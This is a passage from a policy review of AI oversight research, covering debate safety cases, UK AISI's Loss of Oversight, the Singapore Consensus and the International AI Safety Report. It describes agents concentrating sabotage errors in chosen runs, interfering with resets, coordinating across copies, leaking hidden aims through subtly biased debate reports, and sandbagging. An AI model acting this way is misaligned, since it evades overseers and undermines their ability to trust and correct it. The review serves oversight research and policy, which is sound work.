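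Even a careful judge can miss some faults. For example, a debater could define a term differently in two branches of an argument, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. Debates with cross-examination can catch this because they penalize inconsistency, but prover-estimator debate cannot.

The experimental evidence for debate was limited in 2025. Debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read. The benefit did not carry over to tests where the judge and debaters had much the same information, which is closer to a company reviewing its agent's research. Most experiments also used short debates and the same set of reading-comprehension questions.

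Results since then are mixed. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and four co-authors calculated how much of a debate a judge has to read. For any question that debate can settle in principle, the amount grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so a question a thousand times longer adds a small fixed amount of reading. This is encouraging for the amount of work human oversight requires, but the result doesn't address the quality of the few judgments people still have to make.

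Lechner and colleagues studied that quality and found that a few wrong verdicts can cause many mistakes. They constructed cases where a learner makes d mistakes if the judge is always right, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if k verdicts are wrong. With d = 10 and k = 50, that is around 500 mistakes, ignoring constants. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answers apart from 50 false ones, the best methods make about 50 mistakes plus a smaller term. Buhl and colleagues expected judges' random errors to cancel out during training, so that only systematic ones would matter. The new result does not refute this, because it allows the wrong verdicts to fall in the worst possible places, but it suggests that a developer should report where its judges go wrong as well as how often.

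### Staying honest in use

A model that was honest in training may change when it meets new kinds of work, or it may have been pretending. The sketch therefore continues the training for as long as the agent is in use. Debaters argue over each of its answers and actions, and the company regularly retrains it with the same rewards. A version of the model that the company has trained to assess papers also debates the finished paper several times, and staff use the paper only if it passes every time.

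The evidence for this claim would be mostly about engineering. The developer would show that it retrains often enough to stop the error rate from drifting, and that every copy of the model gets the update. In 2025 this was only a design. The claim also fails wherever a few errors could do great damage, because retraining comes after the mistake. Buhl and colleagues say that in those cases the developer would need direct evidence that the model is not faking.

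There is still little practical experience with such oversight protocols. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using them in production. Li and colleagues do mention a method related to debate in large-scale training for mathematical reasoning, where one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. However, proofs are a favorable case, and this method is used in training before release, whereas the sketch requires debate to continue for as long as the agent works.

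### How much error the setting can absorb

The last claim allows for the agent sometimes being wrong. Buhl and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that each error is a deliberate and competent act of sabotage. They argue that sabotaging a paper without being caught takes a certain number of bad actions, Z, and that the agent is unlikely to take that many in one run. The evidence would be an estimate of Z from a study of possible attacks, followed by a calculation. The sketch gives no value for Z.

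In an illustration with invented numbers, an agent takes 100 actions per run, each with a 1% chance of being bad, and sabotage takes five bad actions. The agent averages one bad action per run. If bad actions are independent, the chance of five or more in a run is about 0.34%, or one run in 290. Over 250 runs, roughly one for every working day of a year, the chance of at least one successful sabotage is about 58%.

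Now suppose the agent can choose when to make its errors. It takes five bad actions in one run and none in the next four. That is five errors in 500 actions, so its error rate is still 1%. But it now succeeds in one run out of five, almost 60 times as often as before.

The calculation fails because an average error rate limits how many errors there are, not where they fall. Resetting the data center is meant to prevent coordination across runs by keeping the agent from carrying a plan from one run to the next. Buhl and colleagues admit that this may not be enough. The agent might interfere with the reset, or copies of the same model might coordinate without any contact because they reason alike. In the illustration, every copy could decide to cheat only on questions about a certain topic.

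Retraining would discourage any cheating that the debates catch, so the remaining errors will tend to be ones the judges miss. The protocol from Li and colleagues should help because its guarantee covers every question, which prevents the agent from concentrating a permitted number of errors on questions it chooses. But the protocol cannot help when the judge is wrong. A developer making this claim would therefore need a limit on errors within each run, including runs that the agent might have reason to target.

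### Correct answers that still do harm

Even if all four claims hold, the agent could still influence its readers in ways that nobody checks. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) showed that a debater can pursue a hidden aim while reaching the right verdict. The three work at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and wrote the paper with the Australian AI Safety Institute. Their example is a debate over whether a bridge is unsafe. A debater can prove that it is, using only accurate evidence, but choose evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. The judge then forms a view of the cause, even though nobody asked about it.

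They analyzed the effect in the doubly-efficient protocol from 2023. At each step the debater reports a probability, and its opponent can object only if the report is clearly off. The debater can therefore reveal a fact by shifting every report slightly up or down, depending on that fact. A small enough shift hardly changes its chance of winning, but the information about the fact in the transcript grows at least in proportion to Δ²T, where Δ is the size of the shift and T the number of steps, until the fact is largely revealed.

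The effect builds slowly when the shifts are small. The result that the debater's chance of winning barely changes requires Δ to be below 1/2,400 even in the most favorable case. With a shift of that size, Δ²T reaches 1 only after almost six million steps. A short debate would not last that long, though longer runs by AI agents might.

Holland and colleagues also propose a partial remedy, which stops only the trick they studied. The opponent may add up the deviations over many steps and object if they all lean the same way. An honest debater then still wins at least 60% of the time when its claim is true, while a debater with a large enough steady bias wins less than 1% of the time. Checking 10,000 steps together reveals a bias 100 times smaller than checking one step would, but the judge has to do more work.

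The result concerns what a transcript reveals. Holland and colleagues did not test whether the transcript misleads human readers, and the result does not automatically carry over to prover-estimator debate. But Buhl and colleagues had already acknowledged a similar gap in their sketch, warning that debates about whether a paper is true might miss accurate but subtly misleading statements, which an agent could use for slow sabotage. A company that reads only correct papers could still be steered toward the wrong next experiment. A regulator would therefore need evidence about both the accuracy of the agent's papers and what they lead staff to do.

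### Objections from safety engineers

The sketch borrows its form from industries that have used safety cases for decades, and some specialists from those industries think AI researchers have borrowed too little. In March, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) of the University of York reviewed safety cases for frontier AI in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Their main objection is that these safety cases mostly assess whether a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas engineers in other industries begin a safety case when they begin the design and keep it up to date until they retire the system. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions throughout its development, not because it didn't crash during a test.

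They also found technical faults, such as a claim in the institute's 2024 template on cyber capabilities that rests directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. And they warn of "paper safety", where a safety case becomes a formality that confirms what the company has already decided.

In an appendix, Feakins and colleagues list 13 examples of work on alignment safety cases, including the debate sketch. They report that none of the work they cite on the subject has undergone formal peer review, probably because the field moves so fast. The list is illustrative and includes two company policies, which are not the kind of document that journals review. Some of the theory beneath the debate sketch has been peer reviewed, since the 2023 protocol appeared at a major machine learning conference the following year. Review matters for a case like this one because the sketch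 calls for a proof that the debate protocol works, and the first published proof for its preferred protocol was wrong and the theorem had to be repaired.

The objection about timing applies less to the debate sketch than to most of the others, because its argument is chiefly about how the developer trains the model and continues through deployment with retraining and resets. But it starts from a model already trained on large amounts of text, so it leaves out earlier decisions about data and design. It also does not settle who decides which outcomes are unacceptable or how much risk may remain. In British safety practice, somebody has to take responsibility for the remaining risk and justify accepting it.

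Others doubt that safety cases are the right tool. Ryan Greenblatt, writing on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research in 2025, argued that they harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case does this by collecting evidence about risk throughout development. The debate sketch offers some support to both sides. Its empty boxes show readers what is missing, but a company with a product to release would have reason to fill them with whatever evidence it had.

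For regulators, the sketch has so far been more of a model than a working document. Buhl and colleagues don't mention a request from any regulator, and because their system is hypothetical, nobody could use the sketch to approve a real deployment. They conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques". Feakins and colleagues suggest review by a regulator as a future step. Britain's nuclear industry has had safety cases since 1965, and regulations from 1992 require them for offshore oil and gas installations. In March 2026, Feakins and colleagues wrote that frontier AI still lacked the established regulations and standards that define what a safety case has to prove in other fields, although several AI companies had voluntarily promised safety cases or similar documents. The sketch has had its clearest effect on research, as the basis for the alignment part of UK AISI's research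 agenda.

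## What the UK institute and the Singapore Consensus recommend on oversight

The debate sketch set out what a developer might one day have to prove. A year later, in May 2026, other researchers at UK AISI advised developers on how to protect the oversight they already rely on. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, covers auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. That July, a group of scientists, company staff and officials convened by Singapore published a list of research priorities that includes debate. Both documents recommend research, but nobody is obliged to follow either.

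### Evidence from 25 interviews

Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from frontier developers, governments, NGOs and universities, reviewed the literature and added their own analysis. They examined five sources of evidence about a model. The first three are its behavior, its internal activity and its chain of thought, which is the step-by-step reasoning that current models write out as they work. The fourth is its memory, which overseers can read as long as it stores notes as text. The fifth is honesty training, which teaches a model to be open about its own misconduct.

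Their central finding is that current oversight "rests on foundations that are likely to erode" unless someone intervenes. Today's methods depend on features that future models may lack, such as readable reasoning. The executive summary, which Taylor posted on the forum LessWrong, describes the chain of thought as the most informative monitoring signal available. It also describes the chain of thought as some of the most compelling evidence for persuading decision-makers to act, which is plausible because an official who cannot interpret a chart of a model's internal activity can still read a sentence in which the model plans to cheat.

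The finding is a forecast. UK AISI wrote in a shorter summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems. Taylor, speaking only for himself, described present oversight as "not great, not terrible".

The team identified more than twenty ways in which oversight could degrade and rated the likelihood and severity of each. "Likely" means a 55–75% chance that a problem reaches the stated severity before AI systems fully automate AI research. These ratings are judgments, and the conclusion comes from combining them. As a hypothetical example, if 20 independent problems each had a 10% chance of arising, the chance of at least one would be 88%. The real problems are not independent, because several would follow from the same growth in capability. One problem alone would not end oversight, since developers use several methods at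 once. The ratings justify a warning, but a regulator could not use them to set a threshold.

The experts disagreed on two questions that affect what a developer should have to show. The first is whether latent reasoning, in which a model works in internal states instead of text, will replace today's approach. The second is whether it is enough to watch a model's actions and block or undo suspicious ones. If it is, a developer can base its safety case on those safeguards; otherwise it needs evidence that the model itself is trustworthy, which the debate sketch is meant to provide.

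The experts also disagreed about honeypots, staged situations that test whether a model will misbehave. If these tests mean little, a company should give little weight to a clean result when deciding whether to release a model. They didn't agree either on whether a model that learns honesty in training will stay honest in real use, a claim that the debate sketch also has to support.

### What the institute asks of developers

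In their abstract, Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers track and report changes in the properties that oversight depends on, design systems in ways that preserve oversight, and invest in new techniques as fallbacks. The executive summary adds a fourth recommendation and lists it first. Developers should use a varied set of the techniques they already have, which would probably have prevented some past failures.

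The advice on tracking would be the easiest to turn into a rule. Developers would state which properties their safety claims rely on, measure them, and forecast whether they will last, so that safety arguments do not "silently expire". For example, a company might argue that it would notice sabotage because a monitor reads its model's reasoning. That argument would no longer hold if the next model could do the same work without writing its reasoning down.

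The team wants developers to preserve oversight by keeping the most informative and fragile evidence out of training. If a company trains a model on the model's written reasoning, it can no longer treat that reasoning as an independent check. The team also wants developers to keep reasoning and memory in text where possible, and to keep logs that let investigators reproduce an incident.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry association, had already allowed for exceptions in January. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) described several of its recommendations as considerations that others might override. It gave the example of process supervision, which rewards a model for the steps of its reasoning as well as the final answer. The Forum thought research might eventually favor this method even if it made the reasoning harder to monitor. Process supervision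 is also a way to oversee a model's work, so a developer may have to choose between two kinds of oversight. UK AISI's advice favors keeping the reasoning as an independent check.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), whose authors included researchers at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, had already asked developers to consider how their decisions affect chain-of-thought monitoring. UK AISI extended the request to other kinds of evidence and asked developers to report what they find.

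### Where debate fits in

In a footnote to the executive summary, Taylor and his co-authors say they use "oversight" in a weaker sense than scalable oversight, which they associate with training superhuman systems. This helps explain why debate is not prominent in this advice. Their research priorities are honesty training, methods that examine a model's internals, control by monitoring actions, and more realistic tests. Neither debate nor weak-to-strong generalization is on that list. AI-assisted review does appear, as AI systems that monitor other systems' reasoning, and the team treats threats to these monitors as part of the chain-of-thought problem.

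UK AISI selects different research for different audiences. It gave debate a lot of space in the Alignment Project's agenda for researchers, but it recommends that developers use methods they can run now. This is sensible, since developers are not known to use debate in production. But it also means that debate research has to produce a usable technique before it can inform the institute's advice to companies, while monitoring results can inform that advice immediately.

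Officials could easily confuse the two kinds of research. A company that monitors its model's reasoning well has shown that it can detect misconduct, but not that its staff can tell whether the model's work is correct. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) found a similar confusion in academic and policy writing, which often fails to distinguish oversight from control and so makes it harder to design and evaluate systems that should stay under human supervision.

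UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is mostly about what models can do. It covers two years of research on more than 30 systems in six areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards against misuse, and effects on society. The report does not treat methods for overseeing work that people cannot check as a separate area.

The chapter on loss of control describes an experiment on sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. UK AISI told models to sandbag and tried two ways of detecting it. Monitors read the models' answers and reasoning, while probes looked for signs in their internal activity. With small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, but the monitors became less accurate as tasks got harder. With a larger model on a complex task, both lost accuracy. UK AISI suggested that monitors struggle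 to distinguish deliberate failure from genuine mistakes, which are more common on hard tasks. It had not found any model sandbagging without being told to.

Checking became less reliable as the work became harder, as it does in scalable oversight. But the monitors only had to judge whether the model was trying, and a model that is trying can still write a hundred-page study with a flaw in it.

The *Trends Report* is addressed to governments, industry and the public. A briefing from the House of Lords Library, which serves the upper house of Parliament, quoted its finding that some of the capabilities a model would need to evade human control are improving. This finding describes what models can do and doesn't measure how well anyone can check them.

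### What developers have reported since

By December 2026, no developer or government appears to have replied formally to *Loss of Oversight*. Its recommendation on reporting can still be compared with what companies publish. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind up to mid-October. They looked for five things:

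- access for qualified outsiders to the model's raw reasoning and details of its architecture
- how readable the reasoning is
- how faithfully it reflects what the model computed
- how much harmful behavior the monitors miss
- how much better monitors do when they can read the reasoning as well as see the actions

Each item had been reported by at least one company, but no company had reported all five. The companies also measure the same things differently. Google DeepMind reports readability on the 0-to-4 scale that Davies and Bearman propose, but does not systematically report on faithfulness in its safety reports. Anthropic and OpenAI do report on faithfulness but use different tests, so a regulator could not rank the three companies from these figures.

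A company can also report that a model is harder to monitor and release it anyway. OpenAI did this with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, disclosing a "substantial decrease" in how well people could monitor the model's chain of thought. The disclosure drew criticism, and US senator Chris Van Hollen called for a risk assessment. Davies and Bearman concluded that reputational pressure may not be enough to preserve monitoring. Journalists also reported that Astra's architecture lets it do more reasoning without writing it down, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. If the reports are right, the experts' disagreement about latent reasoning is already becoming a practical problem.

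UK AISI probably did little to bring about the disclosures. Before *Loss of Oversight* appeared, developers had already shared raw chains of thought with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in a pilot assessment covering February and March 2026. The institute seems to have contributed more directly to the measurements. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites both OpenAI and UK AISI for the finding that Astra can do more than its predecessor without a chain of thought and has more control over what it writes in one.

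The closest thing to a government response was Burnham's reading of the institute directors' warning in November. The warning resembles the central finding of *Loss of Oversight*, but it came from the same institute, so it is hardly an independent reply.

### An agenda agreed in Singapore

Singapore organized its first International Scientific Exchange on AI Safety in April 2025. The second took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, the same week UK AISI announced *Loss of Oversight*, and led to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which updates a 2025 document.

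The Singapore Consensus started from research proposals in the International AI Safety Report and similar sources. A steering committee of 14 and everyone at the conference received a draft, which then went through several rounds of revision to bring out the points of broad agreement. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei, and of the British, Japanese and Korean institutes. They took part as individuals, so the text does not commit their employers.

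The Singapore Consensus is meant to guide research funding, standards and international cooperation. It describes itself as "not a policy document", though it comes with a guide that sorts its priorities by policy area. It also argues that research alone will not be enough. According to the paper, existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, but developers need stronger incentives and accountability to adopt them.

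The 2025 edition of the Singapore Consensus places scalable oversight under "control", one of its three research areas. The 2026 edition added a fourth area, societal resilience, because efforts to prevent harm had not stopped incidents from growing. The Consensus gives scalable oversight and the chain of thought a paragraph each, a more even balance than in UK AISI's advice to developers. The paragraph on scalable oversight mentions debate and giving a weaker overseer more computing power, and warns that these methods might not scale to superhuman systems. It does not name weak-to-strong generalization.

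The Singapore Consensus also cites UK AISI's debate sketch in the same paragraph, which shows the institute's research reaching an international document, but it uses the sketch only as an example of work on debate. The paragraph lists better debate protocols as a research goal, along with oversight that still works when people make systematic errors, a problem the sketch raises about judges. It leaves out the sketch's main conclusion, that the safety argument is not strong with current techniques, and its list of the evidence a developer would need, so a policymaker would not learn from the paragraph what to ask a company that used debate.

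Oversight by AI systems also became a more immediate concern between the two meetings. The Singapore Consensus reports that developers now use their own models throughout the company, including to automate safety evaluations and oversight. It calls the lack of verified alignment in these AI overseers a "core research gap" and prioritizes ways to check them.

The Singapore Consensus also warns that better oversight can help a company train a system more capable than people can reliably monitor. It therefore urges caution about "safetywashing", which means using safety to justify work that does not make AI safer overall. A defender of debate could answer that companies will train such systems anyway, and that poor feedback would make them more dangerous. Both points can be true. A regulator would care whether a company used an oversight method to check a system it already had or to justify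 building one it could not otherwise check.

### Ten principles for agents

The 2026 meeting also produced a companion report on AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human involvement. The report has ten principles. Least privilege (giving an agent only the access it needs), traceable identity and auditability apply during design and development. Validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability apply to testing and deployment. Runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight apply once an agent is running.

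For each principle, the Singapore Consensus companion describes the governance context in places including the United States, China, Singapore and the European Union, along with technical practices from industry. Leading developers supplied some of this material, so an authority that adopted the principles might raise standards at other companies while requiring little new from the leaders. The companion acknowledges that some principles are better established than others, and that work on systems with many agents is still at the research stage.

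Requiring human oversight is easier than achieving it. A company could assign someone to approve an agent's work, but that person might be no better able to judge it than the reviewer with the hundred-page study. The main report still describes this problem as unsolved.

The priorities and principles are not binding, and no government or developer appears to have formally adopted either by December 2026. Researchers have paid some attention to the agenda. In March 2026, before the second edition came out, Feakins and colleagues listed the Singapore Consensus and the International AI Safety Report among the research agendas in which safety cases had become prominent.

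### Whose views these are

Interviews and consensus lists tend to reflect the views of the people invited to contribute. The 25 experts in the UK institute's study included employees of AI developers. Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum and Bengio both sit on the Singapore Consensus's steering committee, and many of the Consensus's proposals come from the international report that Bengio chairs.

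The Singapore Consensus also discusses Scientist AI, which Bengio's nonprofit LawZero is developing with a grant from the Alignment Project. It suggests that some approaches of this kind could guarantee that unsafe actions are detected, within known error bounds. It does not add a warning like the one it gives about debate and superhuman systems. Scientist AI may deserve the more favorable treatment, and Bengio was only one of many contributors to the Consensus. Still, an official who sees the idea in both the Alignment Project's awards and the Consensus should not count that as two independent endorsements.

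Taylor and his co-authors partly answer the objection. They reviewed the literature as well as conducting interviews, listed the experts who agreed to be named, and published the disagreements. They also state that the recommendations reflect their own judgment and that not every expert necessarily endorses them, so the 25 interviews don't show that 25 experts support the advice.

The Singapore Consensus had contributors from rival companies and rival governments, which makes it less likely that one company or country dictated its list of research priorities. This breadth does less to correct for opinions that most AI safety researchers share, because people who doubt the field's importance are less likely to attend its conferences. A search for broad agreement also tends to leave out disputes that officials need to know about. For example, an official who knows that experts disagree about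 honeypots has a reason not to accept a clean honeypot result as a company's only evidence that its model is safe.

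## How the International AI Safety Report summarizes oversight research

The International AI Safety Report has closer ties to governments than the Singapore Consensus, which took many of its proposals from the report. Governments nominate experts to review the report. The second full edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February 2026, cites more than 1,400 works. Its section on technical safeguards covers research on helping people check AI work in two sentences totaling 44 words, with nine references.

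An official who reads those sentences learns that such methods exist, that they have "limited reliability", and that it is "not publicly known" how much companies use them to train leading models. Both statements are defensible, but they leave out almost everything a regulator would need to ask a company a specific question.

### How a finding gets in

Suppose an experiment shows that human judges do worse after watching two AI systems debate a long piece of technical work. It will appear in the Report only if the writers learn of it and include it. More than 30 people write the text, led by Bengio as chair, two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists review early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to government nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups. These reviewers can point out that the experiment is missing, and the writers incorporate their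 comments "where appropriate".

The government nominees sit on an Expert Advisory Panel, which gives technical feedback but has no veto. The 2026 edition names 29 countries, the European Union, the OECD and the United Nations as nominating bodies. The January 2025 edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), listed the same bodies plus the United States, whose nominee was an official of the US Commerce Department. CAISI, which tests frontier models for the American government, belongs to that department, so the Report lost a direct connection to it. American companies still took part in the 2026 edition, whose 18 industry reviewers include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

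The secretariat consists of nine staff from UK AISI and five from Mila, a research institute in Quebec. It supports the writers, who have full discretion over the content. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the British government's agreement to the writers' complete independence was important to him. One of the nine references on oversight is UK AISI's own debate sketch. The writers could easily have chosen it on its merits, since few such documents exist, but the citation is weak evidence that anyone outside the institute's circle finds the sketch persuasive.

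Two debate researchers contributed to the previous edition, published in January 2025. Julian Michael, whose 2023 experiment on debate is another of the nine references, belonged to the writing group, and the secretariat thanked Geoffrey Irving for his comments. Neither is listed among the contributors and reviewers of the 2026 edition.

The International AI Safety Report makes no specific policy recommendations, although it sometimes comes close. In the section on models that anyone can download, Bengio and colleagues write that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks". In the safeguards section, they write nothing comparable about checking whether supervisors can judge an AI system's work. They ask policymakers to decide "whether and how" to support research on safeguards and their adoption, and explain that best practices do not yet exist.

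### Why governments do not approve the text

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives governments a much larger role. Scientists write the chapters, and government delegates must then all approve the summary for policymakers line by line. The scientists attend and can reject wording that contradicts the chapters.

This procedure commits governments to the text, since a government that has approved a sentence can hardly dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign academics. If the United States, China and Britain had all approved a line about the limited reliability of current oversight methods, a regulator could quote it to a company as a view the company's own government had agreed to. The Report's line lacks that standing because, according to its disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or the governments that support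 it.

But approval takes time. The IPCC published its assessment of the physical science of climate change in September 2013 and the next one in August 2021. The Report's full editions came out 13 months apart, and the 2026 edition covers evidence published before December 2025, about two months before its release. If an eight-year cycle had begun with the debate proposal in 2018, the second assessment would not have come out until 2026.

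Bengio, the chair, could update the January 2025 edition without the approval of delegates from 30 countries, who would have struggled to agree on an update in a few weeks. The writers finished on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then announced early results for its model o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and reasoning. Before publication, Bengio added a note telling readers that AI had gained capabilities since the writers finished. He admitted that until recently he had thought one of the results was out of reach.

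Governments can also use line-by-line approval to remove awkward findings. In 2014, they removed graphs of emissions by country income group from an IPCC summary. A country with large AI companies might object to a sentence about what those companies keep secret. The Report's procedure is probably better for oversight research, where most experiments are only a few years old, but it leaves officials with a text that no government has to defend.

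In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and produce an annual report that does not prescribe policy. Its mandate comes from all the UN's members, which may give it more legitimacy with countries that had no part in the Bletchley process. But it does not solve the problem of turning research into expectations, because its experts, like the Report's writers, are not asked to write rules.

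Bengio and colleagues describe the two efforts as complementary. They dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright from the 2026 edition to concentrate on risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. UK AISI had already dropped bias, and the same objection applies here. Bengio and colleagues respond that other assessments, including the UN panel's, consider those broader concerns, but this answers the objection only to the extent that these subjects are actually covered elsewhere.

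### From the interim report to 2026

The interim report came out in May 2024, in time for a summit in Seoul, and the first full edition followed in January 2025 with contributions from 96 experts. A short update on AI capabilities appeared that October, and another on safeguards and risk management appeared in November. The 2026 edition is the second full assessment.

The 2026 edition gives less space to technical safeguards than the January 2025 edition did, despite its narrower scope. In 2025, the sections on training more trustworthy models and on monitoring them filled about 17 pages. In 2026, one 12-page section covers safeguards in training, monitoring in use, and tools for tracing models and AI-generated content. The new edition gives 15 pages to risk management practices, including companies' safety policies, and 8 to helping society withstand AI-related harms. Page counts are a rough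 measure because layouts differ, but they fit the writers' stated aim of being more useful to policymakers, who can influence company policies more easily than training methods.

The writers did look for new work on oversight, since three of the nine references appeared between February and May 2025, after the first edition had gone to print. However, the 2026 section's list of progress since the previous edition covers layered safeguards and better resistance to attacks but does not mention oversight. Readers therefore cannot tell whether oversight methods have improved, although they can see that the literature has grown.

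### Two sentences on a long problem

The two sentences end a passage about reinforcement learning from human feedback. Bengio and colleagues explain that people's approval is a flawed stand-in for good behavior because people make mistakes and have biases. They then mention "methods for helping humans better evaluate solutions to complex tasks with AI assistance", cite the nine works together, and add the sentence about reliability and use.

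The International AI Safety Report describes the problem of oversight more fully than the proposed solutions. In a table of difficulties with human feedback, it gives the example of a user who asks whether a 75-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls should take warfarin, a blood thinner. The model answers that the drug could prevent a stroke but also cause internal bleeding. Judging this answer takes medical expertise, and even an experienced doctor would need time. This example is a small version of the problem with the hundred-page study, and readers without a technical background can follow it.

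The International AI Safety Report also describes, in its section on loss of control, an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, without making the answers more correct. This is close to the failure that scalable oversight is meant to prevent. An official who reads both passages will learn why developers need better ways to check AI work, but little about which ways have worked.

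Another table summarizes 17 technical safeguards, with a few sentences on the strengths and limits of each. It has rows for reinforcement learning from human feedback, monitoring a model's chain of thought and keeping a human in the loop, but none for debate or other AI-assisted evaluation. The glossary defines "safety case" and "human in the loop" but not "scalable oversight".

The writers probably made this omission because they saw AI-assisted evaluation as a way to improve human feedback, which already had a row in the table, and not as a safeguard of its own. Limited use by companies cannot explain it. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, and mathematical methods of verification share a row and get nine sentences of discussion, even though the writers say that both have seen little use in production systems. Treating AI-assisted evaluation as part of human feedback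 is reasonable in a chapter on training, but it hides debate's other main use, checking a deployed model's outputs, which *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Protocols* (2025), by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, also describes.

### The nine references

Four of the nine works report experiments in which a judge hears arguments and then picks an answer. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael and colleagues had people argue over questions about a text that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after consultancy, where a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with language models in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help,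 and model judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48%. Kenton and colleagues (2024) extended such tests to other subjects. The fourth work, the benchmark by Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, includes a small trial on school mathematics.

Khan and colleagues' paper has a much lower reference number than the other eight, which suggests that the Report first cites it in the section on manipulation. The experiment is relevant to both manipulation and oversight. Judges got more answers right when debaters were made more persuasive, even though no one was directly trained to be honest. This result depends on having two sides, which matters to officials because a persuasive adviser without an opponent could lead judges to get fewer answers right.

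Three other works study ways to give people or models help short of a full debate. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) chose tasks that specialists could do but that ordinary participants and the AI models of the time could not do alone. They used the specialists' answers to score the results. Participants who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant did substantially better than the assistant alone and better than they had done without it. Bowman and colleagues called the chat a trivial baseline and presented the result mainly as a sign that researchers could study scalable oversight before superhuman systems exist.

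In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to critique computer code, partly on code in which people had planted bugs. The critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Teams of people and critics caught about as many bugs as the critics alone, with fewer false alarms. Of the nine works, this one comes closest to a test that a regulator could ask a company to run, because planting bugs gives reviewers a known number to find.

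*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) tests whether criticizing a criticism is easier than criticizing the original work, and whether criticizing that second criticism is easier still. For example, a reviewer who cannot find the flaw in a proof might still be able to judge whether someone else's objection to it is sound. Experiments with people, AI systems and both together support the idea. The results are encouraging, but even if each step is easier, the reviewer still depends on someone having raised the right objection at the start.

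The last two works fit the Report's description less well. Du and colleagues (2023) had several copies of a language model discuss a question until they agreed, which improved the answers' mathematical and factual accuracy. No person or weaker system judges the discussion, so the method is not a form of supervision. UK AISI's debate sketch is an argument about a hypothetical system, and much of its evidence is missing.

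"Limited reliability" therefore covers very different things. In Michael and colleagues' study, it describes a measured error rate, since judges were wrong in 16% of cases after a debate. For the critics, it could refer to missed bugs or to invented ones. For the debate sketch, it can only mean that nobody has shown that the argument holds. The IPCC attaches probability ranges to words such as "likely", and the UK institute's researchers did something similar in *Loss of Oversight*. The report gives no scale for "limited", so companies with good and poor results could both claim that the word fits.

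The nine references are also less independent than a reader might assume from their number. Bowman is an author of three of them. The Report marks five as industry-affiliated, meaning that an AI company published them or that more than half of their authors have company ties. Kenton and colleagues' paper is not marked, although its authors worked at Google DeepMind. These ties don't make the results wrong, and company researchers are often the only people with access to the necessary models, but a regulator should know that much of the evidence about overseeing AI companies' products comes from AI companies.

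### Oversight elsewhere in the Report

The section on loss of control uses the term scalable oversight, which it defines as research "where one set of AI systems is used to oversee other AI systems". This differs from the definition in the safeguards section, which is about helping people, and from older definitions. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* quotes Bowman and colleagues, who define the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the relevant skills. It traces another definition to 2016, when Dario Amodei and colleagues described the problem as making good use of limited human oversight.

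The difference could affect what a rule requires. If scalable oversight means only that AI systems watch other AI systems, a company meets the definition by running an AI monitor, without having to show that the monitor can judge work beyond its own ability or that any person can tell when the monitor is wrong.

The bracketed definition has a single reference, *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), and the text does not give its results. Engels and colleagues treated oversight as a set of games between a weaker overseer and a stronger system. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent can expect about 1 point for every 10 the opponent scores. They then estimated how often a chain of models, each overseeing a somewhat stronger one, could successfully oversee a system 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.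 The chain succeeded about 52% of the time in a debate game and less than 14% in each of the three other games.

These results come from simplified games, so 52% is not an estimate of the chance that a company's oversight will work. Still, the International AI Safety Report cites the work in a list of methods that researchers are "advancing", and policymakers would have learned more from an estimate that oversight fails about half the time in the best case.

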